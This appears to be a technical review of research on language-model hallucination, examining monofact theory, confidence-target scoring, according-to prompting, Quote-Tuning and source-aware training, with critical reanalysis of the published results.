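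A model that knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 birthday questions scores 800 if it abstains on the rest. If it guesses random dates for the other 200, it gains about half a point and gives more than 199 false answers on average. A leaderboard based on this score would rank the guessing model slightly higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The abstaining model in the example still scores 800, while the guessing model drops to about −995.

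The proof shows which behaviour earns the higher score, but not how much these scores influence the training of models. It still matters for quotation, because a model that answers only when it has a source will score lower on ordinary accuracy than one that also guesses, unless the experiment counts abstentions separately.

### Experiments with rare and repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact occurs in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then had them generate 10,000 records. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the monofact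 rate, which the bound allows because miscalibration also rose.

A bigram model's false records consist of copied fragments, like the false Eiffel Tower sentence with a QUIP-Score of 100%. Every neighbouring pair of items occurs in the training data, but the pairs come from different records.

The researchers then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, models from 2019, on 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven attributes such as birth date, hometown and employer. They repeated a small share of the biographies many times to make the models overconfident. In the best-known result, they trained the smallest T5 model on data with a monofact rate of 27.65% and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

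But the repetition impeded learning. The model's error rate on questions about specific facts stayed at about its level before the intervention, whereas without the repetition it kept falling slowly.

In GPT-2, repetition at the end of training made hallucination worse, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8% to 10%. In T5, repetition at the start had no lasting effect on hallucination. Repetition at both stages helped none of the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that differences in architecture are responsible, but they did not test this.

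The 40% improvement could also occur without the model knowing anything more. The hallucination rate is measured on text the model writes without being asked a question, so a model could lower its rate by producing the 500 repeated biographies more often. Miao and Kearns warn that the method could make models favour the repeated facts. If it does, it moves a model partway towards pure repetition, with the same loss of coverage.

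### Consistency against breadth

Other theoretical work studies what a model could achieve with unlimited training data. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) represents the truth as an unknown "language", which is an infinite set of valid strings. The language is one of a known list of candidates, and the model receives more and more random examples from it. The model is consistent if it eventually outputs only valid strings, and it has breadth if it can eventually output every valid string it has not yet seen.

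A small example shows how avoiding errors can conflict with breadth. Suppose the language contains either all whole numbers or all but one, and the number 57 has not appeared in the training data. If the model outputs 57, it may be wrong, because 57 could be the exception. But if there is no exception, a model that never outputs 57 lacks breadth. Further training examples may include 57, but infinitely many other numbers will always remain unseen.

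Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that consistency alone is possible for any countable list of candidates, using an algorithm that loses breadth as it receives more examples. Kalavasis and colleagues then proved that for most interesting lists, no model that writes one token at a time can achieve both consistency and breadth. Later work extended this result to other kinds of generators.

Pure repetition is an extreme case of this trade-off. The basic definition of consistency in this theory counts a repeated training example as an error, since the aim is to produce something new. Kalavasis and colleagues allow repetition in some of their results. A model that only repeats its training data is then consistent but has no breadth, because at any moment it can produce only finitely many strings from an infinite language. It fails even a relaxed definition of breadth that allows a model to miss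 any finite number of valid strings.

Both goals become possible if the model also receives examples labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to use human feedback after pre-training. A trusted corpus contains no such labels, so training a model to quote from it would not supply them.

A model can also gain breadth by tolerating some errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every pair of hallucination and breadth levels, there is a collection of languages for which a model can reach those levels but nothing stricter. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that hallucinations make breadth possible and can be made rare, but not eliminated. These results concern infinite sets and do not predict how often a chatbot will be wrong.

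### How far the assumptions hold for real corpora

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one fact, though a real web page usually states many. They treat this limit mainly as a convenience, but concede that several facts in one document might make models hallucinate less. They also do not count monofacts in a real corpus, and only suppose a rate of about half for posts about people's lunches. An actual count would require a program that recognises the same fact in different words.

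False statements in real corpora do little to weaken the lower bound, since they should only add to a model's errors. But a model that only repeats its training data is no longer guaranteed to avoid errors, because it can repeat those false statements.

The assumption that false statements vastly outnumber true ones fits dates and references, but not yes-or-no questions, where each true answer has only one false alternative and a guess is right half the time.

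Websites copy from one another, so web documents are not independent samples. If a corpus contains ten copies of a page, facts found only on that page occur ten times and no longer count as monofacts, but the copies add none of the facts that the corpus lacks. The monofact rate would then understate how much is missing. Developers remove many duplicates, which should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Even a complete corpus also misses whatever happens after its last document.

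Regularity is probably the least realistic assumption. As the Alemayehu example showed, a name alone can make some unseen statements more likely than others. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness, but the bound weakens as patterns become stronger.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) studies what happens when some unseen statements are more plausible than others. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. In the chemistry task, the model received a set of elements, some target properties and a partial description of the crystal structure. An answer counted as a discovery if it was the exact formula of a material that entered a database after the training data ended. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose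 combination of elements occurred only once. Such a combination is a monofact in a looser sense than a statement that occurs only once.

In both tasks, discoveries increased steadily with the monofact rate. In a further chemistry test on materials from the same period as the training data, hallucinations increased too. The researchers' theory predicts both increases, because a model that guesses among plausible candidates will get some right and some wrong. If half the candidates are true, it should make about one discovery per hallucination. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same chemistry examples three or five times instead of once, the benefit of a high monofact rate disappeared. Where facts follow patterns, a model that only repeats its training data therefore misses discoveries it could have made by guessing.

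The theory has more difficulty explaining why models have invented references. Most papers appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so their monofact rate should be low, and the bound gives little reason to expect models to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every reference along with everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) supports this idea with small models trained on random strings, including one with about 15,000 parameters, or one per fact. Some strings that were not facts received the same high confidence as the facts, much like the false positives of a Bloom filter. A model with too little memory therefore cannot reliably keep to its training data. Looking facts up in a database avoids this problem, and Kalai and Vempala note that it can help even if the database contains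 only the training data.

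## Experiments that ask models to quote

The simplest way to make a model keep to its training data is to ask it to, which Weller and colleagues did in 2023 by adding a sentence such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to ordinary questions. They called the method according-to prompting. The models had no documents to consult, so any quotation had to come from what they retained from training. The best instruction increased quotation in all the larger models. Its effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent in ChatGPT and larger in one other OpenAI model. The researchers did not compare hallucination rates with and without the instruction.

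### The instructions and the questions

The researchers first tried eight instructions that pointed ChatGPT towards Wikipedia and three that pointed it away, and compared them with the question alone. Two of the three asked for information from Reddit, a discussion site, or GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the other told the model not to use Wikipedia. If adding any sentence to the question made ChatGPT quote more, these three should have done so too.

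The questions came from four sets:

- Natural Questions, with 3,360 real Google searches whose answers are at most a few words long;
- TriviaQA, with about 7,000 questions from trivia websites;
- HotpotQA, with about 7,000 questions that take two steps of reasoning;
- ELI5, with 1,507 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm 5", which need an answer of about a paragraph.

QUIP-Score measures how much of the output's wording occurs in a 2020 copy of Wikipedia. For accuracy, Natural Questions and TriviaQA use exact match, the share of answers identical to one in the answer key. HotpotQA uses F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. ELI5 has only ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording resembles answers that people wrote on Reddit, so its scores reveal little about whether the answers are true.

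Exact match is strict enough to reject correct answers. When the researchers asked in which part of the digestive tube starch is first digested, ChatGPT correctly wrote that "the initial digestion of starch occurs in the mouth", but this would fail if the answer key contained only "the mouth".

### Quotation and accuracy in ChatGPT

The table gives QUIP-Score and exact match for all twelve versions of the prompt, in percent.

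| Instruction after the question | Natural Questions: QUIP-Score | Natural Questions: exact match | TriviaQA: QUIP-Score | TriviaQA: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 77.8 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 35.7 | 76.6 |
| Use information from Wikipedia | 35.3 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 76.3 |
| Reference Wikipedia | 34.6 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 75.9 |
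| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 33.6 | 78.8 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 31.7 | 70.1 |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 33.0 | 30.2 | 31.7 | 73.2 |
| Go to Wikipedia's website and find direct quotes | 32.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 72.7 |
| "Based on evidence from Wikipedia:" | 32.8 | 34.0 | 31.1 | 77.3 |
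| Do not use Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 30.4 | 76.9 |
| Use information from GitHub | 28.2 | 32.4 | 26.7 | 74.3 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 75.8 |

The instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia produced the most quotation. On Natural Questions, it raised QUIP-Score by 4.2 points and exact match by 1 point, or about 34 more correct answers out of 3,360. On TriviaQA, quotation rose by about as much, but exact match fell by 1.2 points, or more than 80 fewer correct answers. On HotpotQA, QUIP-Score rose from 28.3 to 30.4 and F1 from 35.7 to 36.2.

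ChatGPT clearly responded to what the instructions meant. Asking for Reddit or GitHub cut its overlap with Wikipedia by about five points or more on both sets. Instructions that steered it away from Wikipedia also lowered accuracy on all three short-answer sets, which is some evidence that such steering does harm. But on TriviaQA, seven of the eight instructions that favoured Wikipedia lowered accuracy too, so almost any added sentence seems to have made ChatGPT a little less accurate on that set.

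The two instructions that mentioned direct quotes did badly. The one that announced a quote raised QUIP-Score by only one point on Natural Questions and cut exact match from 32.9 to 27.6. On TriviaQA it left quotation almost unchanged and lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. Weller and colleagues do not explain these results. The instruction reads like the beginning of a reply, so ChatGPT may have continued it with a long sentence where the answer key has two or three words. The drop would then be mostly due to format. Alternatively, a model asked for a quotation may pick one that doesn't answer the question.

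If quoting itself improved accuracy, the prompts that produced more of it should tend to score higher. Across the twelve prompts, the correlation between quoting and accuracy, newly calculated from the published scores, is 0.23 on Natural Questions and 0.09 on TriviaQA, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. There is little sign of a strong relationship, but twelve prompts on one model are too few to rule out a moderate one.

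The scores also do not separate wrong answers from abstentions. A model that follows "only" strictly might decline a question when it can recall nothing from Wikipedia, and exact match would count that as an error. The researchers do not report how often ChatGPT declined, so the lower accuracy on TriviaQA does not necessarily mean more false answers.

### A larger gain in text-davinci-003

The method's best result comes from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Instructing it to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised its exact match from 24.3 to 29.3 on Natural Questions and from 68.2 to 71.8 on TriviaQA, and its F1 on HotpotQA from 29.2 to 31.3. QUIP-Score rose by five to six points on each set. A five-point increase over 3,360 questions is too large to be due to chance.

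It is less clear why accuracy rose. To save money, Weller and colleagues tested only one instruction on the models other than ChatGPT, and compared it only with the question alone. Without the Reddit and GitHub versions, we can't tell whether mentioning Wikipedia helped or whether another sentence would have worked as well. The format of the answers could again explain the increase. GPT-J and Koala, two smaller open models in the study, got very low exact-match scores because they wrote phrases like "the answer is…" before the answer. An instruction that made text-davinci-003 answer more briefly would raise its score even if no more of its answers were correct.

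The paper's introduction reports relative increases in overlap ranging from 5% to 105%. The largest was for FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google with 11 billion parameters, whose QUIP-Score on ELI5 rose from 14.9 to 30.6. The 20.6% accuracy gain that the researchers report for text-davinci-003 is also relative and refers to the five-point rise on Natural Questions.

Weller and colleagues also write that the instruction improved both quotation and performance in every model, but their results do not support the claim about performance. ROUGE-L on ELI5 fell slightly for ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and GPT-J. The researchers reasonably discount the drop for ChatGPT, since an answer that sounds more like Wikipedia will sound less like Reddit. But the same reasoning applies to the rises for Koala and FLAN-T5, which are therefore weak evidence of better answers. The researchers tested GPT-4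 only on ELI5, where its QUIP-Score rose from 21.0 to 24.7, so the study has no accuracy result for its strongest model.

### The answer came before the quotation

For the short-answer questions, the researchers asked for a brief answer, then a semicolon, then an explanation, and calculated QUIP-Score from the explanation alone. When asked about starch with the Wikipedia instruction, ChatGPT again answered that it is digested in the mouth, then explained that salivary amylase, an enzyme found there, breaks starch down into simpler sugars. Because ChatGPT gave its answer first, the explanation could not change it.

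The instruction came before both the answer and the explanation, so it could affect both. For example, it might make the model more likely to recall an encyclopaedia article, which would improve the answer and add quotations to the explanation. But the quoted words came after the answer, so they cannot have made it more accurate unless the model had prepared the passage internally before it began to write, which the experiment cannot detect.

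Weller and colleagues chose this order to show that their gains did not come from having the model write out its reasoning or recite a relevant passage from memory before answering, both of which often improve answers. The order serves that purpose, but it also excludes perhaps the most natural way for quotation to help, in which a model recalls a sentence from a trusted page and then takes its answer from that sentence.

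Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters could not reliably produce an answer and an explanation in the required format, so the researchers used a separate prompt for each. The first prompt asked only for the answer. The second repeated the question and the model's answer, asked for a detailed explanation of "why this is true", and added the Wikipedia instruction if the experiment called for it. The instruction therefore came after the answer and could not affect it.

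On Natural Questions, the instruction to quote raised FLAN-T5 XXL's QUIP-Score from 23.5 to 33.2, but its exact match stayed at 13.3. Koala's exact match did not change on any of the sets either. FLAN-T5's answers did not match the answer key on 87% of the questions, and the second prompt still asked it to explain why its answer was true. Many of the explanations must have been for wrong answers, and the instruction to quote made those explanations sound more like Wikipedia.

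The researchers' example of a better-grounded wrong answer, in which GPT-J completes Smokey Bear's slogan, has this form. Without the instruction, GPT-J answered "Only you can see me" and explained that smoke is a sign of fire. With the instruction, it answered "Only you can remember", described memory as "an internal mental process" that all humans share, and concluded that the answer to the question was "yes". The two answers differ, so GPT-J's first step evidently did not always give the same result, but on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA its exact-match scores with and without the instruction were within 0.1 points of each other.

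ELI5 avoids the problem of order because the researchers measured quotation in the same paragraph that answers the question. But its only quality score measures how closely an answer resembles Reddit answers, so the study's automatic scores never measure both quotation and truth in the same text.

### Hallucinations counted by hand

The study's only direct data on hallucination come from a check of 200 outputs on Natural Questions. Weller and colleagues divided outputs into four bands by QUIP-Score, drew 50 at random from each band, and judged whether each output was a hallucination. They checked the outputs against the answer key and the passages supplied with the questions, and searched Google when unsure.

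| QUIP-Score | Hallucinations among 50 outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 11 | 22% |
| 50% to 75% | 6 | 12% |
| 75% to 100% | 3 | 6% |

Hallucinations were less than a third as common in the top band as in the bottom one, but this compares only three cases with ten. The researchers do not report a significance test, so the figures below are new calculations from their counts. A test for a trend across all four bands gives a z-score of about −2.3. If hallucination were unrelated to QUIP-Score, a trend at least this strong in either direction would occur about one time in fifty. The evidence is weaker when only the top and bottom bands are compared, where Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Hallucination and QUIP-Score are probably related, but 200 outputs give only a rough estimate of how strongly.

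The check does not show that the instruction reduces hallucination either, because the researchers grouped the outputs by score, not by prompt. They do not say which model wrote the outputs or whether the prompts mentioned Wikipedia. High-scoring outputs may also come from easier questions about well-known subjects, which models tend to answer correctly and with quoted text.

Even if quoting caused the whole trend, instructing models to quote would prevent few hallucinations. Along a straight line through the four bands, the hallucination rate falls by about five percentage points per band, or 0.2 points for each point of QUIP-Score. The best instruction raised ChatGPT's average QUIP-Score on Natural Questions by 4.2 points, which at that rate would prevent hallucination in fewer than one answer in a hundred. Moving outputs from the bottom band to the top could in principle prevent many more,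 but no instruction came close to doing that.

The hand check also casts some doubt on exact match as a measure of truth. No model in the study matched the answer key on more than 35% of Natural Questions, yet the researchers judged at most 22% of the outputs in any band to be hallucinations. Most of the answers that failed exact match must therefore have passed the hand check. They may have given the right answer in other words, or the checkers may have counted only some wrong answers as hallucinations. Weller and colleagues do not define "hallucination" for this check, so it is hard to know which.

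### Size, training and popular subjects

The instruction increased quotation only in models that were large enough. The researchers compared different sizes of FLAN-T5 and of OpenAI's models, ranging overall from 220 million to 175 billion parameters. The instruction made no difference in the smallest FLAN-T5 models and reduced quotation in the smallest OpenAI models. In the largest models of both families, it increased quotation well beyond the margin of error. Larger models can store more text and are better at following instructions, and either could explain the result.

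A comparison of two models with 11 billion parameters each suggests that following instructions matters a good deal. Google made FLAN-T5 XXL by training T5 further on tasks phrased as instructions. Mentioning Wikipedia in the prompt roughly doubled FLAN-T5's QUIP-Score but made little difference to the score of a T5 model without that training. The extra training probably taught FLAN-T5 little of Wikipedia's text, so the ordinary T5 presumably retained similar passages but did not produce them on request.

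Weller and colleagues interpret the effect of model size as a sign that hallucination may decrease as instruction-following models get larger. But they measured quotation, and a larger model that quotes more on request may also be more accurate for unrelated reasons, such as knowing more.

ChatGPT quoted more when a question was about something its training data probably mentioned often. The researchers counted how often a question's subject and answer appeared in the same passage of the Pile, and sampled up to 400 questions from each frequency band in each question set. QUIP-Score rose with the count under both prompts, and rose faster when the prompt asked for Wikipedia. So the instruction increases quotation least on rare subjects, where a model most needs help. Earlier research had found that the same count strongly predicts whether a model answers correctly, so a subject's popularity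 may increase both quotation and accuracy.

Some of the extra quotation may come from imitating Wikipedia's style rather than recalling its text, and the experiments do not distinguish the two. For example, someone on ELI5 asked why a toothbrush in the throat makes people gag when food does not. ChatGPT's ordinary reply went straight to the difference. With the Wikipedia instruction, it first defined the gag reflex as "a natural protective mechanism of the body" and listed the places that trigger it, as an encyclopaedia would. Stock phrases like this are likely to occur somewhere in Wikipedia, so a model can raise its QUIP-Score by using them without recalling any particular article.

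### Medical and legal questions

The researchers also built filters for PubMed's medical articles and for the US tax code, and asked ChatGPT to answer according to those sources.

| Questions | QUIP-Score without and with the instruction | Accuracy without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, on the findings of medical papers | 54.1 → 59.6 | 48.2 → 49.6 |
| MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam | 45.1 → 45.9 | 53.3 → 54.0 |
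| MedicationQA, patients' questions about medicines | 36.7 → 39.6 | Not measured |
| SARA, on how tax law applies to a case | 4.4 → 13.3 | 52.0 → 55.0 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets where it was measured, but never by more than three points. On MedQA, the instruction also included a reminder to give a multiple-choice answer, because ChatGPT otherwise failed to do so properly. It is unclear whether the comparison prompt included the same reminder. If it didn't, the reminder could explain the 0.7-point gain.

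The tax questions had the largest rise in quotation. Each describes a case and a ruling, and the model has to decide whether the ruling follows or is contradicted. ChatGPT always answered that the ruling followed until the researchers told it to choose contradiction unless it was certain. Its accuracy scores of 52% and 55% are both close to what guessing would achieve if the two answers were evenly split. Tripling the overlap with the tax code did not make ChatGPT good at applying it, which is unsurprising because a statute contains the rule but not the outcome of a particular case. Even after the increase, about 87% of the character sequences in its explanations did not appear in the code.

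### Publicity and later models

The researchers' university, Johns Hopkins, publicised the study in its news outlet, the Hub. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Hopkins researchers discover a new technique*, the researchers had developed "a method to reduce the likelihood that LLMs hallucinate", and models given the prompts were more likely to quote the requested source than to make up false answers. The experiments support the claim about quoting but do not establish the one about hallucination, since the researchers never counted hallucinations with and without the prompt.

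The Hub's article begins with the New York lawyer who submitted court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. None of the study's question sets includes requests for references, so its results do not show whether the prompt would have helped him. The article also describes the search for matching text as a way to tell whether a model was "making things up", but a sentence with a made-up date can score 87%, as the Eiffel Tower example showed.

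The Decoder's *Researchers show two words can reduce AI hallucinations* reported "a 5-15% increase in the accuracy of cited information". That range describes relative changes in the study's scores, and QUIP-Score measures overlap with Wikipedia, not accuracy. Weller and colleagues contributed to this confusion by calling the method an effective way to make models generate "more factual information".

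The paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2024, and all the models it covers are now old. A limited search of preprints and news in December 2026 found no replication with models from 2025 or 2026. Repeating the experiment would be fairly cheap, and a new version could improve on it by asking for the quotation before the answer and counting abstentions and false answers separately under each prompt. Newer models follow instructions better, so they might quote more on request. They also get more questions right without help, which would leave less for the instruction to improve.

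*HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in longer conversations, prompts models to cite sources within their answers, but not to quote them. Every question carries this prompt, so there is no comparison without it. Asking models from 2025 to cite their sources did not ensure that the citations were correct. Across seven models or settings, the number of incorrect references in answers to research questions ranged from 152 for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode to 433 for DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references in later turns, perhaps because it treated its own earlier mistakes as information.

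## Experiments that train models to quote or to name their sources

Instructing a model to quote Wikipedia usually raised its QUIP-Score by only a few points. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) raised the score by about 20 points by training the model to quote, which they call Quote-Tuning. The trained model also did better on a test of truthfulness, although nothing in its training distinguished true answers from false ones. Other researchers have trained models to name the document that states a fact, which improved the references much more than the answers.

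### How Quote-Tuning works

Quote-Tuning requires no human ratings, and the finished model answers without consulting any documents. The training has three steps:

1. The model writes 32 different answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions.
2. A program calculates each answer's QUIP-Score against Wikipedia. It then looks for two answers to the same question whose scores differ by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none do, it drops the question.
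3. The researchers train the model to prefer the answer in each pair that quotes more.

The researchers used the model's own answers instead of passages from Wikipedia partly because a quotation inside an answer is more likely to fit the question. The length rule keeps the model from learning to write shorter or longer answers instead of quoting more. Without it, the average answer to Natural Questions shrank from about 118 tokens to 106.

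The third step uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without first building a separate model to rate them. For a question *x*, let *a* be the answer that quotes more and *b* the answer that quotes less. The loss for this pair is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. Each ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a change in the ratios counts. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their main model.

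At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the expression inside σ is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes answer *a* 100 times as probable and doesn't change the probability of *b*, the loss falls to about 0.58. This is a small change per token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so in an answer of 100 tokens, each token has to become only about 5% more probable.

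The formula does not measure whether an answer is true, so if the answer that quotes more gives the wrong year, training still makes that answer more probable.

### How much more the models quoted

Zhang and colleagues mainly used Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta. They compared Quote-Tuning with the best instruction from the according-to experiments and with generating 32 answers from the original model and keeping the one with the highest QUIP-Score. The table gives results in percent for new questions from Natural Questions and for ELI5, which was not used in training. ROUGE-L again measures similarity to a reference answer.

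| Method | Natural Questions: QUIP-Score | Natural Questions: ROUGE-L | ELI5: QUIP-Score | ELI5: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| Instruction to use only Wikipedia | 36.2 | 22.9 | 28.0 | 18.3 |
| Best of 32 answers by QUIP-Score | 50.4 | 23.3 | 37.6 | 18.7 |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5 | 24.2 | 41.4 | 18.3 |

A model trained with Quote-Tuning quoted more in a single answer than the original model did in the best of 32 answers. Quote-Tuning also raised the score on Natural Questions by 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 11 for Starling 7B, all models from 2024.

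In a separate experiment, the base version of Llama 2 7B continued Wikipedia passages from their first 32 tokens. Quote-Tuning raised the model's QUIP-Score from 25.7 to 59.2. Ordinary training on the real continuations of 20,000 passages raised it only to 29.1, so training on comparisons between the model's own outputs improved quoting much more than training on more Wikipedia text did.

General ability fell slightly. Llama 2 7B Chat's scores dropped by 0.7 to 1.6 points on four benchmarks covering knowledge, school mathematics, reasoning and common sense.

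Some answers that quoted more were also better. When asked who has won the most MVP awards in the NBA, the original model named LeBron James, although it credited Bill Russell with more awards in the same sentence. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and said he "won the award a record six times", a phrase that also appears in Wikipedia. The correct answer scored 60.6%, compared with 3.9% for the wrong one.

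But an answer can also quote more without becoming more accurate. Both versions of the model correctly gave the top speed of the wireless standard 802.11a as 54 megabits per second, but the trained model added some background and scored higher for quotation (32.3% against 7.1%). When asked where the saying "monkey's uncle" came from, the trained model called the origin uncertain and suggested the late 19th or early 20th century. That answer scored 52.9%. The Wikipedia passage traces the phrase to 1925, the year of the Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution, but the answer mentions neither the date nor the trial. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, so it may have rewarded stock phrases.

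### Why similarity to Wikipedia is weak evidence of correctness

Zhang and colleagues treat the rise in ROUGE-L on Natural Questions, from 22.4 to 24.2, as a sign that the answers became slightly better. However, the training rewarded overlap with Wikipedia, and the reference answers are Wikipedia paragraphs. An answer that sounds more like Wikipedia will tend to share more words with those paragraphs whether or not it is correct, so using the higher score as evidence that quoting improves answers is circular.

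The results in the table fit this explanation. Choosing among the original model's answers by QUIP-Score, without any training, also raised ROUGE-L on Natural Questions. On ELI5, whose reference answers come from Reddit instead of Wikipedia, ROUGE-L fell slightly after Quote-Tuning. BARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how well one text matches another, rose slightly on Natural Questions and fell slightly on ELI5.

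Like QUIP-Score, ROUGE-L changes little when a date is wrong. When asked when the 14th season of *Grey's Anatomy* comes out, the original model said 26 September 2018, and the trained model gave the correct date, 28 September 2017. Changing 2017 to 2018 in the trained model's answer would make it wrong but alter only one of the words that ROUGE-L compares.

The measure of fluency has a similar weakness. The researchers used Llama 2 7B to calculate how predictable each answer was, and counted more predictable text as more fluent. Llama 2 was presumably trained on Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's sentences should score as more fluent. Counting right and wrong answers would have avoided the problem. Natural Questions includes short answers that a program can check, but Zhang and colleagues used only the paragraphs.

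### The gain in truthfulness

TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is a better test because it measures whether an answer is true instead of how closely it resembles Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues used two automatic judges, made by fine-tuning an OpenAI model on earlier human ratings. One rated whether each answer was truthful and the other whether it was informative. A refusal can be truthful, since it asserts nothing false, but it isn't informative.

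After Quote-Tuning, the share of truthful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. The share that were both rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. The rest of this table follows from those figures by subtraction:

| Judges' verdict | Original model | After Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative | 46.6% | 51.5% |
| Truthful but uninformative | 7.6% | 10.3% |
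| Informative but false | 45.4% | 38.0% |
| Neither | 0.4% | 0.2% |

About a third of the rise in truthful answers thus came from uninformative ones. For example, when asked whether rats are good at cooking, the trained model replied that it had no information about their cooking abilities. The judges counted this as truthful. The original model had replied that rats are not known for their cooking abilities, an answer that was both truthful and informative.

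Zhang and colleagues infer that the model's answers became more truthful because it relied more on Wikipedia, which is a fairly reliable source. This is plausible, and refusals alone cannot explain the increase of 4.9 points in answers that were both truthful and informative. But a more cautious, encyclopaedic style might explain part of it. In one example, the original model's answer was that people often attribute a famous saying about insanity to Albert Einstein, and the judges marked this false. The trained model's answer was the same but added that it is unclear whether he said or wrote it, and the judges marked this true. The addition improves the answer, but a model could learn to add such qualifications without recalling anything about Einstein.

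The researchers do not report QUIP-Scores for these answers, so their results do not show whether the answers that became true also contained more quotation. Some were too short to contain much. For example, "The sun appears white when viewed from space." has only 21 sequences of 25 characters, and the original model's false answer was the same sentence with "yellow" in place of "white".

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA gives better evidence of a real change, because a model cannot refuse or choose its own wording. The model picked the one correct answer on 32.8% of questions, up from 30.2%. But the study has no comparison with a model trained on pairs chosen for something other than quotation, such as a formal tone, so even this gain may not be due to quoting.

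None of these tests counts fabrications, such as invented references. Zhang and colleagues cite Weller and colleagues for the claim that more quoting "leads to fewer hallucinations", but that claim rests on a manual check of 200 outputs, which found only an association between the two.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, had the opposite aim. They wanted models to copy less of their training data, partly because of copyright and privacy. The study still gives some idea of how much a model's knowledge depends on exact wording. For each model, they collected 16,000 passages that it could recite almost exactly and had a larger model paraphrase them. They then used direct preference optimization to train the original model to prefer the paraphrases.

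After this training, the share of well-known books and poems whose opening Llama 3.1 8B could recite fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 64.0% to 61.2%. Quote-Tuning, which trained Llama 2 to quote more, also lowered its MMLU score, by 0.7 points. A model can evidently lose most of its ability to recite and keep most of its knowledge, although MMLU does not test whether statements the model writes itself are true.

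### Training a model to name its source

A model tuned to quote its training data still gives no references. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to follow each answer with an identifier for the training document that states it.

The data is fictitious so that every fact can be traced to its source. Each of the 100,000 documents combines facts about two to four invented people, and each fact appears in only one document. Each document's identifier joins the first three letters of the people's surnames. For example, a document about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

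The researchers continued pre-training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on documents that included these identifiers. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with the answers and identifiers supplied, and tested it on questions about the other half.

Putting a document's identifier only once, at the beginning or end, taught the model very little about citing documents outside the fine-tuning set. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model learned to link the identifier with the whole document, whereas a question and its answer supply only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, but it made the training text about 80% longer.

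A method that needed less compute placed the identifier at the end of the document and trained the model to follow its answer by reciting the rest of the document, up to and including the identifier. For instance, when asked where Joslyn Valdez studied, the model should answer Harvard University, recite the next sentence, about Ellie Kemp's career, and then give the identifier. The model is quoting training data, but the quoted sentence helps it find the reference and doesn't support the answer.

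The model trained with the identifier after every sentence answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. However, its first choice of document was right for only 47.3% of its correct answers.

Khalifa and colleagues conjecture that the training improves the model's answers by grounding it better in its data. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When they replaced the surname identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, correct answers rose further, to 95.9%, but the share of those answers for which the model named the right document fell to 39.8%.

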